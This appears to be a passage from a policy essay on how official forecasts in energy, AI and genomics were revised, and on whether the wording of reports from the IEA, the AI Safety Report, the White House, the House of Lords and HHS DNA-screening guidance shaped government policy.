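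Governments, energy companies and investors use the *World Energy Outlook* in planning, and Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (2024) calls it one of the most influential annual publications on energy and climate. Hans-Josef Fell, a former German member of parliament who led the Energy Watch Group, a renewable energy advocacy organisation, said that the *Outlook*'s false predictions had led to high investment in fossil fuels and nuclear power. Low solar projections could plausibly have this effect, since a bank that expects a small solar market will lend less to panel factories, and a grid company will build fewer connections for solar farms. But nobody can observe how much governments and firms would have invested with better projections. The projections may have slowed solar investment, but they did not prevent it, as solar power grew tenfold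 beyond the projection.

The agency could have kept its policy scenarios and added a single page comparing earlier projections with actual installations, to warn readers such as banks not to treat the central scenario as the most likely outcome.

### Updating reports on AI

The full *International AI Safety Report* was partly out of date before it appeared. Its 96 contributors finished writing on 5 December 2024. Before publication in January 2025, OpenAI released early test results from a new model, o3, which did much better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. The chair, Bengio (2025), added a note at the front saying that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind, when reading the risk assessments, that AI had gained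 capabilities since the team wrote them.

A note signed by one person can be ready within days, while a text discussed by 96 people takes longer, but the note carries only that person's authority. Bengio named the risks that the results might affect, including cyberattacks, biological attacks, job losses and loss of control, but did not revise any of the assessments. A health official reading the chapter on biological weapons would have known that it might understate the danger, but not by how much. Nobody outside OpenAI yet had the evidence to estimate this, and Bengio pointed out that there was no public information about how o3 performed on more open-ended work.

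By the autumn the writers had decided that one report a year was too slow. They published a first Key Update on 15 October 2025 and a second in November. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) introduced the first in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They wrote that models trained to reason step by step had been a recent development with uncertain implications in January and were now used daily by millions. Since the start of the year, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25%, and the best score on FrontierMath had risen from about 10% to about 25%.

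The value of an update depends on how fast the subject changes. The next full edition came out in February 2026, 14 months after the first closed to new evidence. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, a figure from December 2024 would have been too low by a factor of four to 11 by then. The October 2025 update cut the longest wait for new figures to about ten months and, at the same rate of doubling, the largest error to a factor of three to six.

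The February 2026 edition opens with a page of key developments since the previous one. Its seven entries report, for example, that AI use had reached at least 700 million people a week and that testing models before release had become harder. The page helps a returning reader, but a minister would also want to know which conclusions from 2025 the writers had strengthened, weakened or dropped. The page does not list those changes.

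The two publications also measure progress differently. The October article gives the length of software tasks that AI systems complete half the time, which rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, gives the length of tasks that systems complete reliably, which rose from under ten minutes to about half an hour. Both lengths roughly tripled, so the accounts agree, but an official who compared "over two hours" in October with "half an hour" in February might conclude that AI had got worse.

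A change of scope can mislead in a similar way. The 2026 edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the 2025 edition covered. Bengio and colleagues explain in a footnote that they narrowed the report to risks from the most advanced systems. Readers who miss the footnote could think these problems had eased.

The British AI scenarios took much longer to reach the public. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote its first set quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) has a cover date of January 2024 and warns that it might have missed some evidence and that parts might soon be out of date. GO-Science published it in April 2025, about 18 months after the summit. At the doubling rates above, AI task lengths would have grown at least sixfold in that time. GO-Science published a replacement on 15 June 2026.

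By then, departments across government had used the first set to test their policies. The new edition lists changes to the method and the reasons for them. For example, the authors separated job losses from the level of AI use so that readers would not confuse the two. The list does not cover changes to the findings. In the first set, the Government Office for Science expected a few large companies to dominate the most advanced AI over the next few years, with more potential for that to change later. It now expects their dominance to continue or increase towards 2030. A department that had planned for a more open market by the end of the decade would have to compare both documents to find this out.

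### A procedure for revising

These cases suggest a procedure that an advisory body can follow whenever it replaces a published assessment.

1. Print the date on which the authors stopped collecting evidence next to the publication date. Bengio gave the 2025 report's closing date in his chair's note. A reader of the British scenarios who saw only "April 2025" would have thought the evidence much fresher than it was.

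2. Publish a change log, with the old wording of each main conclusion beside the new. The IPCC already keeps something like this for its own use, in a table of corrections that tells editors which sentence to replace and with what. For the public it has drawn a chart of climate sensitivity estimates from Charney's panel to 2021, with the evidence behind each one listed underneath.

3. Give a reason for every change. Readers should respond differently to new evidence, a new method, a new scope and a new choice of words, as the table shows.

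4. Notify people who relied on the old text. The body should mark the old version as superseded, with a link to the new one, and write to the departments it knows have used it. It can ask each of them which decisions rested on the old conclusions and whether the new ones would change them.

| Change | Reason | What a user of the old text should do |
|---|---|---|
| The IPCC raised the lower end of climate sensitivity from 1.5 to 2.5°C in 2021 | New evidence | Recalculate plans that relied on low warming |
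| GO-Science separated job losses from AI use in 2026 | Better method | Recheck plans that assumed the two would rise together |
| The AI Safety Report left out privacy and copyright in 2026 | Narrower scope | Keep using the 2025 text on those subjects, allowing for its age |
| GO-Science renamed "safety" as "security" in 2026 | Clearer wording | Nothing |

Readers can't tell from an update date alone what changed. For example, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025), a web page presenting the October update of the AI Safety Report, gives 1 June 2026 as its last revision date but does not list the changes. An official who had read the page in 2025 would have to reread it, or find an old copy, to learn whether anything important had changed.

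A body that keeps a change log can also test itself for slow updating. Once the log has six or seven revisions to the same forecast, readers can check whether they all go in the same direction. If they do, the body should explain why, or move its next estimate further than the latest evidence alone would suggest. The AI Safety Report can't yet be tested this way because it contains few numerical forecasts. Each update has recorded that AI improved, but without an earlier estimate of how much it would improve, nobody can tell whether the writers were surprised.

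### The costs of frequent revision

The most obvious drawback of revising more often is that it takes more expert time. More than 100 people guided the 2026 AI Safety Report, which was reviewed by outside specialists, government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. A monthly edition could not get all of that review, so it would have fewer checks and less claim to represent a wide range of views. The chair's note in 2025 was an extreme case, written by one author in a few weeks.

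Frequent changes also make planning harder. A coastal engineer or a school inspector needs guidance that stays the same long enough to act on. Officials who receive a new forecast every month may start to ignore them all, including an important one. Others may put off decisions until the next edition, as the EU's food and cosmetics officials did while they waited for a new definition of nanomaterials.

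Some revisions are also temporary. The IPCC lowered the bottom of its climate sensitivity range in 2013 and raised it by one degree in 2021. A government that had relaxed its plans after the first change would have had to tighten them again. The reversal suggests that governments should be slow to act on a change whose cause scientists cannot yet explain, though it doesn't show that the IPCC was wrong to report the conflicting evidence in 2013.

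The test for slow updating can also detect overreaction. If a body's upward revisions tend to be followed by downward ones, it is overreacting to new results. Suppose a panel raises its estimate from 20% to 35% after one striking demonstration of a technology, then lowers it to 22% when nobody can repeat the result. If this keeps happening, the panel should raise its estimate only part of the way, perhaps to 25%, until someone confirms the finding.

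An advisory body can limit these problems by updating measurements more often than judgements. For AI, a small staff could publish test scores and the length of tasks AI systems can complete every month, using the same measures each time and adding no new conclusions. The full expert group could then revise its forecasts once or twice a year, or earlier if a measurement crossed a threshold the group had already agreed on. Officials would have current figures without having to interpret a new official view every few weeks.

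The right interval between revisions also depends on how quickly the estimate can become seriously wrong. The best estimate of climate sensitivity was the same in 2021 as in 1979, so a government that missed one IPCC report lost little on that question. Missing one edition of the AI Safety Report could have led a government to underestimate by a factor of ten the length of the tasks AI systems complete.

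## How official AI reports shaped AI policy, 2016 to 2026

An outdated or badly worded assessment does harm only if it changes what governments do, and that is hard to prove. In October 2016 a White House council wrote that human-level AI was at least decades away. The first US order placing requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models came seven years later. The council's wording may not explain the delay, since governments delay for many reasons and the order might have come just as late if the council had written nothing.

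### A test for whether wording delayed a policy

Three kinds of evidence would support the claim that advisers' wording delayed a policy.

1. **Use.** Ministers, laws or budget papers cite the assessment, or repeat its phrases, when they explain the decision.
2. **Timing.** The decision came after the assessment and soon enough for the assessment to have influenced it.
3. **Rival explanations.** Lobbying by companies, fear of losing business to another country or a change of government would not have produced the same delay anyway.

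A delay in passing AI law is, by itself, weak evidence that reassuring advice caused it. Suppose the US Congress had a 90% chance of passing no AI law over four years if advisers ignored human-level AI, and a 95% chance if they called it distant. The absence of a law would then be only about 1.06 times (0.95/0.90) as likely with the reassuring wording as without it.

The test can also miss a real effect. Officials who read that a danger is decades away may never discuss it, so they never write a document that cites the report. Looking for proposals that officials turned down partly solves this problem, because officials usually have to give reasons for a refusal.

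### Two early cases

The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) found no "immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" in *Language and Machines* (1966). By its count, the US government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that the report ended substantial US funding for some twenty years, and the timing partly supports this. But projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, while others continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, still counted Georgetown University among the few institutions with projects, although Hutchins writes that its main project had received no funding after 1963. The committee also based its advice on its view that the government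 did not need the technology. One translation service used only about 300 of its 4,000 contract translators in an average month. The report probably hastened and prolonged a decline that had already begun.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. His 1973 report correctly doubted that general-purpose AI would be possible in the twentieth century, and questioned whether it ever would be. Some accounts blame him for the cuts in British AI funding that followed, but the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018) says it is unclear whether his report led to cuts, and notes that American AI research went through a similar slump independently of him. Any effect had ended by 1983, when the government launched the Alvey Programme, a £350 million computing research effort that included AI, in response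 to state-backed projects abroad, particularly in Japan.

### The 2016 White House report

In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the National Science and Technology Council defined general AI as a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". In a covering letter, the president's science adviser and the chief technology officer called general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. The council advised that long-term worries about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy".

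The report's own evidence was less settled than this. A footnote gave a range of expert opinion on the arrival date from 2030 to centuries away. A later chapter cites a survey in which half the AI researchers gave human-level AI at least a 50% chance by 2040. Müller and Bostrom conducted that survey with four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and their paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), reported an even chance by about 2040 to 2050.

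These dates are hard to reconcile with "very unlikely". If the annual chance is constant from 2016 and the cumulative chance reaches 50% in 2040, the chance within 20 years is about 44%. If it reaches 50% in 2050 instead, the chance within 20 years is about a third. The council had reason to discount the survey because AI researchers had a long record of optimism. In 1957, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, and it took 40 years. But the council also cited a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. That finding is a reason for low confidence in any date, including a reassuringly distant one.

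The council's passage on the survey also leaves out the result most relevant to its policy advice. Müller and Bostrom found that the experts saw about a one-in-three chance that very advanced AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

### The 2016 expert survey

While the council was working, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran a larger survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In May and June 2016 they asked 352 machine learning researchers, about a fifth of those they had contacted, when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine.

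Both figures come from the same forecast, but they could lead to different policies. A minister who hears "45 years" may leave the matter to a successor, while one who hears "a one in ten chance by 2025" may ask what preparations would cost. If the probability rose linearly between the two dates, it would be about 22% after 20 years, which is "unlikely" but not "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale.

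The survey's figures also warrant low confidence. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at all tasks within 45 years, but when Grace and colleagues asked some of them a logically similar question, about the automation of all occupations, the figure was 122 years. Respondents with first degrees from Asia expected machines to outperform people at all tasks in 30 years, and those with first degrees from North America in 74. The answers also depended on whether the question gave a year and asked for a probability, or gave a probability and asked for a year.

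The council could not have used these results, which came out seven months after its report. Later advisers could have.

### JASON and the House of Lords

Two more official reports followed within 18 months. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, mainly on defence, answered questions from the Pentagon in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, made up of members of Parliament's upper house, took evidence from experts and companies and reported in April 2018.

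| Report | View of general AI | Date or probability | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, October 2016 | Not "for at least decades" | "Very unlikely" within 20 years | Long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy |
| JASON, January 2017 | "No present signs" of a revolution | None | The Pentagon's research on general AI should be modest |
| House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, April 2018 | "Little to no progress" | None | No AI-specific regulation at this stage |

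JASON and the Lords committee described the present, but readers could easily take their words as forecasts. In this field, present signs were a poor guide to what would come next. JASON had described how the "broad and unforeseen successes" of neural networks, a decades-old technique, had jolted AI since about 2010. It had also listed Go, at which machines now beat people, as a skill long thought to need something like general intelligence. Experts who have just been surprised should be slow to infer that another surprise is far off. JASON nevertheless wrote that most computer scientists thought the claimed existential threats from AI "at best uninformed".

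The evidence behind the statements was also thinner than it might seem from the number of reports. The Lords committee cited one witness, the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, for "little to no progress". JASON supported its view by quoting a panel of AI researchers convened by Stanford University, and the White House council had also used that panel's report. The panel found no cause for concern about an imminent threat, but it looked only as far as 2030.

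Press coverage then made the wording stronger. JASON's remark was about present signs, but ITPro's headline, *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*, excluded the danger altogether. The same thing had happened to the 1966 translation report. Its committee recommended research on computer aids for translators, and its chairman asked for reasonably large funding for computational linguistics, but Hutchins writes that the public and many scientists concluded that machine translation was hopeless.

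### From "probably decades" to "little impact"

A forecast that something is probably decades away is not enough reason for a government to ignore it. Coastal towns build defences against floods that will probably not come for decades. To justify inaction, an adviser must also argue that early action would achieve nothing or that the chance of an early arrival is too small to matter.

Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues put the chance that machines would outperform people at everything within nine years at 10%, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run outcome would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction. Multiplying the two gives 0.5%, or one in 200. The calculation is crude because it combines an average with a median and assumes that an early arrival is no more dangerous than a late one. But a one in 200 chance that a catastrophe will begin within nine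 years is large enough to justify some precautions, even though the same researchers thought the technology was probably 45 years away.

Preparing rules also takes time. The EU proposed its AI law in April 2021, and most of the rules were originally due to apply in August 2026, more than five years later. At that speed, a government that wanted rules in place by mid-2025, when the survey's nine years ended, would have had to propose them in early 2020.

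The White House council argued that the right policies for the near to medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears about superintelligence were justified. In either case, it said, the government should deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety, and pay for research on longer-term ones. If this was true, the date of general AI hardly mattered to the council's advice, which could have been the same if the forecast had been ten years instead of decades.

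The premise was reasonable in 2016 because a rule for very powerful models would have applied to almost nobody, and the measures useful at the time, such as research and hiring experts, made sense on either view. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worries about the risks the council set aside, welcomed the support for long-term research. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result "very promising".

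The premise could also stop being true, and the council named no event that would make it reconsider. It did recommend that a subcommittee monitor AI, keep a list of milestones and report on them to senior officials. Researchers had suggested several milestones during its consultations. One was a system that could apply what it had learned from translating English into Spanish to translating Chinese into French, or to writing poetry in Russian. By 2023 widely available chatbots could do all of these tasks. If the council had added that reaching such a milestone would reopen its advice on long-term risks, the list would have been a revision trigger.

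### Applying the test to the American and British reports

Judging by timing alone, the council's report could have influenced American policy, since the federal government placed no requirements on developers of the most powerful models for the next seven years. But the change of president is a strong rival explanation. The council reported at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, and Donald Trump took office three months later. Within two weeks Trump had ordered agencies to identify two existing regulations to repeal for every new one, which discouraged new rules on any subject, whatever advisers thought about AI.

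The council was cautious about regulation. It advised officials to start from existing rules and to look for ways to lower costs where new ones might slow innovation. It would probably have given this advice about drones and self-driving cars even if it had forecast that general AI was close.

The Pentagon provides a closer example of advisers discouraging a proposal. In its request to JASON, it said the military "must develop the science base" for general AI, and JASON replied that spending on it should be modest. If the Pentagon followed this advice, it may have had fewer staff who understood such systems when private companies began to build more general ones. The effect on policy was probably small, though, because JASON was advising on a research budget. JASON also noted that only large organisations with enough data and computing equipment could do much of the leading work.

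In Britain, the evidence that officials used the report is much clearer. The Lords committee advised that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate", and the UK Government agreed in its June 2018 reply. But it justified its answer by citing its Industrial Strategy, which had promised a flexible approach to regulation five months before the committee's report. A House of Commons committee had called specific AI rules premature in October 2016, and the Royal Society had argued for regulating AI sector by sector in 2017.

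The government's other replies suggest that it accepted advice that suited its plans. The Lords committee wanted Britain's definition of autonomous weapons brought into line with other countries' definitions, but the Ministry of Defence had "no plans" to change it. The committee also asked for a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to agree a common framework for AI. The government did not commit to one in its reply, and Britain's first such summit took place in November 2023. Accepting this advice might have brought international action forward by four years.

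The committee favored waiting because it thought existing regulators were best placed to judge whether their sectors needed new rules. This reasoning also had little to do with general AI, so a peer who expected human-level AI by 2030 could have agreed with it for hospitals and banks.

Talk of distant risk is easier to find in political debate. In 2024 Baroness Stowell, who chaired a Lords committee on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, warned against missing opportunities "out of caution for far-off and improbable risks", as DIGIT reported. In February 2026 Lord Ranger told the House that most experts expected artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, "if at all", and then asked what the government was doing to help small AI companies win its contracts (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The excerpt includes no source for his dates, which are close to those in the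 survey of 2012 and 2013.

Some members of the House saw the issue differently. A House of Lords Library briefing covers a question to the government about keeping advanced AI safe and controllable. The member asking cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about future autonomous systems that might evade human control. Politicians evidently still bring up distant dates when they want to change the subject, but such speeches are not evidence that ministers dropped a policy because of them.

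### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It proposed banning a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring by public authorities, and setting requirements for high-risk ones, such as sorting job applications. It also proposed requiring companies to tell people when they were dealing with a machine. The draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which others could adapt to thousands of uses.

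| Date | Step | Treatment of general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No separate rules |
| December 2022 | Member states' position | Some requirements, with details to follow |
| June 2023 | European Parliament's position | Duties for developers of "foundation models" |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Duties for all such models, and more for the most powerful |
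| August 2024 | Act enters into force | Rules to apply from August 2025 |
| November 2025 | Commission proposes delaying the high-risk rules | No change to the date for these models |

Governments had begun drafting language on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT appeared, and its success sped up the change. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted the additions, arguing that developers of these models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. They did so partly to protect European companies trying to catch up with American ones. The next month Parliament and the member states agreed on binding duties and the computing threshold for the most powerful models.

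The American and British reports probably did not cause the original gap. EU product safety law regulates products by their intended purpose, because a regulator needs to know what a toy or a medical device is for before testing it. The Commission built the AI Act on the same model, and would probably have done so regardless of forecasts about general AI.

Like those reports, though, the draft assumed that AI was either narrow, built for a particular job, or general, able to match people at everything and a long way off. The White House council wrote that developers had found it infeasible to turn a single narrow system into a general one. The Lords committee limited its inquiry to narrow systems unless it said otherwise. A chatbot that drafts contracts, writes software and tutors children, but cannot do everything a person can, fits neither category. Lawmakers who thought in these terms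 had little reason to write rules for it. Greater candour about when human-level AI might arrive would not have helped much, because the technology that overtook the draft came earlier and was not human-level AI.

Expert surveys would not have given the Commission a clear warning either. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported a survey from late 2019 in which researchers gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2060. Among those who had also answered the 2016 survey, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. The expected dates of several near-term milestones moved earlier. An official who looked only at the date for human-level machine intelligence would have felt reassured, but the milestones might have raised doubts about whether the draft was already out of date.

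In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing rules for high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. By then official assessments expressed more concern about AI than earlier ones had, so reassuring wording cannot explain the delay. The Commission proposed it because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, and because it wanted to reduce the burden of regulation on European businesses, many of which had lobbied for a pause.

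### American policy from 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety test results to the federal government. This requirement makes little sense unless very capable models might be dangerous, so the council's premise that the same policies would work in either case no longer held. The council's old advice did not prevent a fairly quick response once the technology was in public view, since Biden issued the order 11 months after ChatGPT's release.

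Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The full *International AI Safety Report* came out nine days later and included a warning from its chair that AI had advanced since the team finished writing, so the scientific advice was not becoming more reassuring. Bommasani contrasts the speeches of two American vice presidents at international AI summits. In 2023 Kamala Harris spoke of addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk". In 2025 J.D. Vance said, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." The change of government explains this reversal well, and the advisers' wording adds almost nothing to that explanation.

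AI policy changed again under the same president, so an election cannot explain the shift. In September 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Two years of visible progress in AI probably influenced the change more than any advisory report did, although the timing alone cannot prove this. The accord also shows that competition and lobbying can affect a policy's form as well as its date, since companies usually prefer commitments they can negotiate to legal requirements.

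### Whether waiting avoided bad rules

Some people think the delay was useful. A law on general AI written in 2017 would have relied on the ideas of that year, when one suggested sign that general AI was near was a robot that could do all the housework. The EU acted earlier than most, but it had to add a new set of rules to its draft within three years, and its standards were still not ready in 2025. Governments that waited could study real products and learn from the EU's difficulties, which is one side of the evidence dilemma.

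This is a good argument against detailed early rules, but not against early preparation. In 2017 a government could have hired specialists, built a laboratory for testing AI systems and given itself the power to ask developers for information, without predicting what the systems would look like. These steps would have cost little even if general AI had turned out to be 45 years away, and they would have been useful for chatbots too. Britain set up its institute for testing advanced AI only in 2023.

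Starting early helped the EU. The Commission's draft of the AI Act was wrong about the technology, but lawmakers were already negotiating it when ChatGPT appeared. They could therefore correct it by adding duties for general-purpose models, and they agreed the whole text within 13 months. If the Commission had waited until early 2023 to begin, a negotiation that also took three years would have ended in 2026.

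## How official genomics reports shaped policy

Advisers on genomics often named sums of money, lengths of DNA and dates, so it is easier to trace how governments used their wording than it was for general AI.

### The 1988 genome plan

In February 1988, a committee of the US National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academies, proposed in *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* that the government spend $200 million a year for 15 years, or $3 billion in all, to read the human genome. The genome is the sequence of about 3 billion chemical units, called nucleotides, in a person's DNA.

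The committee gave no probability of success. It admitted that the necessary techniques did not exist, but thought the prospects of developing them were good if the government paid for a focused effort. The government could therefore help this conditional forecast come true by providing the money.

The committee also recommended that laboratories start at once on maps showing where genes and other landmarks lie, but delay large-scale sequencing "until technical improvements make this effort appropriate". Large-scale sequencing means reading every nucleotide in the genome in order. Meanwhile, pilot projects would try to read about a million nucleotides in a row, five to ten times the longest stretch anyone had managed. The committee did not specify what cost or speed would count as "appropriate", so the project's managers had to decide.

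A large pilot study began in 1996, according to BioCentury's *National Center for Human Genome Research other research news* (1996). Six centres would sequence about 3% of the genome in two years, and if that worked, the project would expand and finish by 2005. At the pilot's pace, the whole genome would have taken about 67 years. Sequencing the other 97% in the remaining seven years meant working about nine times as fast, within the five- to tenfold improvement the committee had asked for.

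The Human Genome Project finished in April 2003, 15 years after the committee's 1988 report and two years ahead of the 2005 target. The American share cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, roughly a fifth less than the committee's $3 billion estimate after adjusting for inflation. The forecast held partly because of competition the committee had not foreseen. In 1998 the private company Celera announced that it would sequence the genome in three years, and the public project moved its own deadlines forward.

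Whether the forecast held also depends on what counts as completing the sequence. The committee's ultimate goal was "the complete nucleotide sequence", but the 2003 version left out about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the technology of the time could not sequence. Scientists published the missing parts in 2022, 34 years after the report.

Time's *The Gene Hunt* reported that the committee's endorsement "really turned the tide" for the project. *The Human Genome Project after a decade* (Burris, Cook-Deegan and Alberts, 1998) describes the report as the basis for the first joint plan by the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy. But Alberts had chaired the committee, so he was partly judging his own work.

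The government might well have paid for some kind of genome project even without the committee. The two agencies were already spending about $30 million that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$3-Billion Effort to Map Every Human Gene Sought*, and advisers to the Department of Energy had separately proposed reaching $200 million a year. The committee probably affected the order of the work more than the decision to start it. Most of its members advised putting a single agency in charge, but the two agencies ran the project together.

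### What happened to the cost

Sequencing one human genome at the centres funded by the US genome institute cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 by 2022, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*. The cost fell 190,000-fold, halving about every 14 months. If it had halved every two years, the pace usually associated with computer chips, a genome would still have cost about $65,000 in 2022. The steepest drop came in 2008, when the centres adopted a new generation of machines.

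The committee had hoped for improvements of five to ten times. After 2001 alone, laboratories achieved a more than 100,000-fold improvement. The plan predicted the project's cost well but later progress poorly, because the committee looked ahead only as far as the first genome.

That time frame suited an agency planning a budget, but a legislator concerned about medical privacy needed to know when ordinary patients might have their genomes sequenced. In the summary, the committee gave one sentence to the ethical, social and legal implications, which it felt "can be adequately addressed".

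Congress did not ban genetic discrimination by employers and health insurers until 2008, the year the cost of sequencing fell most steeply. The law does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. Members had introduced the first bill in 1995, so they had known about the problem for 13 years, and the genome project had paid for research on these questions from its early years. Opposition from business groups explains the delay much better than the committee's one sentence does.

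The committee was deliberately cautious about sequencing, and its caution worked. If the government had built large sequencing centres in 1988, it would have spent much of the budget on slow methods that laboratories were about to replace. The committee could have added a rough, low-confidence range for the cost of sequencing a genome ten years after the project ended. Legislators would then have known that the price would keep falling, even if the range was far too high.

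### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies also make DNA to order, and a customer could try to buy genetic material from a dangerous virus. To prevent this, suppliers screen orders by comparing each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checking who the customer is. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the first federal advice on screening, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, in 2010. Suppliers could choose whether to follow it.

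HHS left short single strands of DNA out of its screening guidance because it was harder to make a dangerous agent from them and screening them would burden suppliers. It also limited the guidance to sequences from pathogens and toxins that the government already regulated. Some commenters on the draft wanted a wider list, but HHS replied that nobody could yet define one clearly enough for all suppliers to apply it consistently. HHS promised to review the guidance "on a regular basis" and said the guidance would have to change as the technology, the industry and the risk changed.

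HHS opened a review ten years later, writing in the Federal Register (2020) that rapid advances "necessitate periodic reevaluation". It published a draft in 2022 and the final *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) on 13 October 2023, exactly 13 years after the old guidance took effect.

By then scientists could build long sequences from very short pieces more accurately, and many laboratories had benchtop machines that make DNA. HHS extended the guidance to these machines and to all types of DNA and RNA at least 200 nucleotides long. It recommended lowering the minimum length to 50 nucleotides within three years.

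HHS knew in 2010 that short strands were a weak point, since it promised to keep examining them. It could have added to that promise a condition for reopening the guidance, such as independent laboratories reporting that assembling genes from short strands had become routine.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) made screening a condition of federal funding for the life sciences. Researchers had to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers who declared that they followed its rules. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had required the framework, partly because of fears that AI would make it easier to misuse biology.

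After revoking that order, President Trump ordered officials on 5 May 2025 to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. It was unclear which rules applied in the meantime. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, noted that the new order did not explicitly cancel the framework. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes the earlier requirements as "countermanded" and what would come next as uncertain.

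The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organisation. Suppliers to federally funded researchers will have to run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that NIST, the US standards agency, has verified. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

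| Version | Status | When officials would review it | What could change it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | Voluntary | "On a regular basis" | Changes in the technology, the industry or the risk |
| 2023 guidance | Voluntary | "Periodically" | New risks and feedback from users |
| 2024 framework | Condition of federal funding | Every two years "or as appropriate" | Four kinds of scientific advance |
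| 2026 policy | Condition of federal funding, with outside checks and penalties | At least every four years | NIST's upkeep of the list of dangerous sequences |

Of the versions before 2026, the 2024 framework came closest to specifying what would prompt a revision. OSTP listed four kinds of advance that would inform updates, including new evidence about which sequences cause disease and better prediction of what an unknown sequence does. But these are areas of research to follow, with no specific event that would show that "advances in predictive modeling" had happened.

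HHS warned in 2023 that someone might evade screening by designing a harmful protein with a completely new sequence. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that some screening software missed them, and that software makers had since improved their products. If OSTP had promised to reconvene its experts after any such finding, they would have had to meet that month. Officials were by then already two months behind on replacing the framework for other reasons.

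### What the screening documents changed

The most specific recommendation in the 2023 guidance, the 50-nucleotide minimum, lasted longest. OSTP turned the guidance's "within three years" into a fixed date, 13 October 2026. The Trump administration replaced the framework but kept the 50-nucleotide minimum, which it will enforce about a year later than OSTP had planned. Specialists may agree that 50 is a sensible length, so officials might have chosen it even without the guidance. Still, a later administration can adopt a specific number or date more easily than a word like "periodically."

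Politics explains why screening became compulsory better than the wording of the 2010 guidance does. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the momentum to security concerns in both parties, support from the industry and a series of biosecurity incidents. Suppliers that screen have a commercial reason to support a rule for everyone, since they compete with firms that save money by not screening. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA companies in calling for a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

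HHS also had a reasonable defence for its caution in 2010. Most suppliers already screened all their orders for double-stranded DNA, and the industry updated its own standards in 2017 without waiting for the government. A binding rule based on a vague list of dangerous sequences could have delayed ordinary research and caught few criminals. The ten-year gap before the review may have done little harm, although nobody can know how many risky orders were filled by suppliers that did not screen.

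The new policy has several gaps. It covers only researchers with federal funding. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that people could still split an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that NIST would have enough money for its new duties.

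Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to private customers. NTI wants the resulting law to require a review every two years; the new policy requires one every four years.

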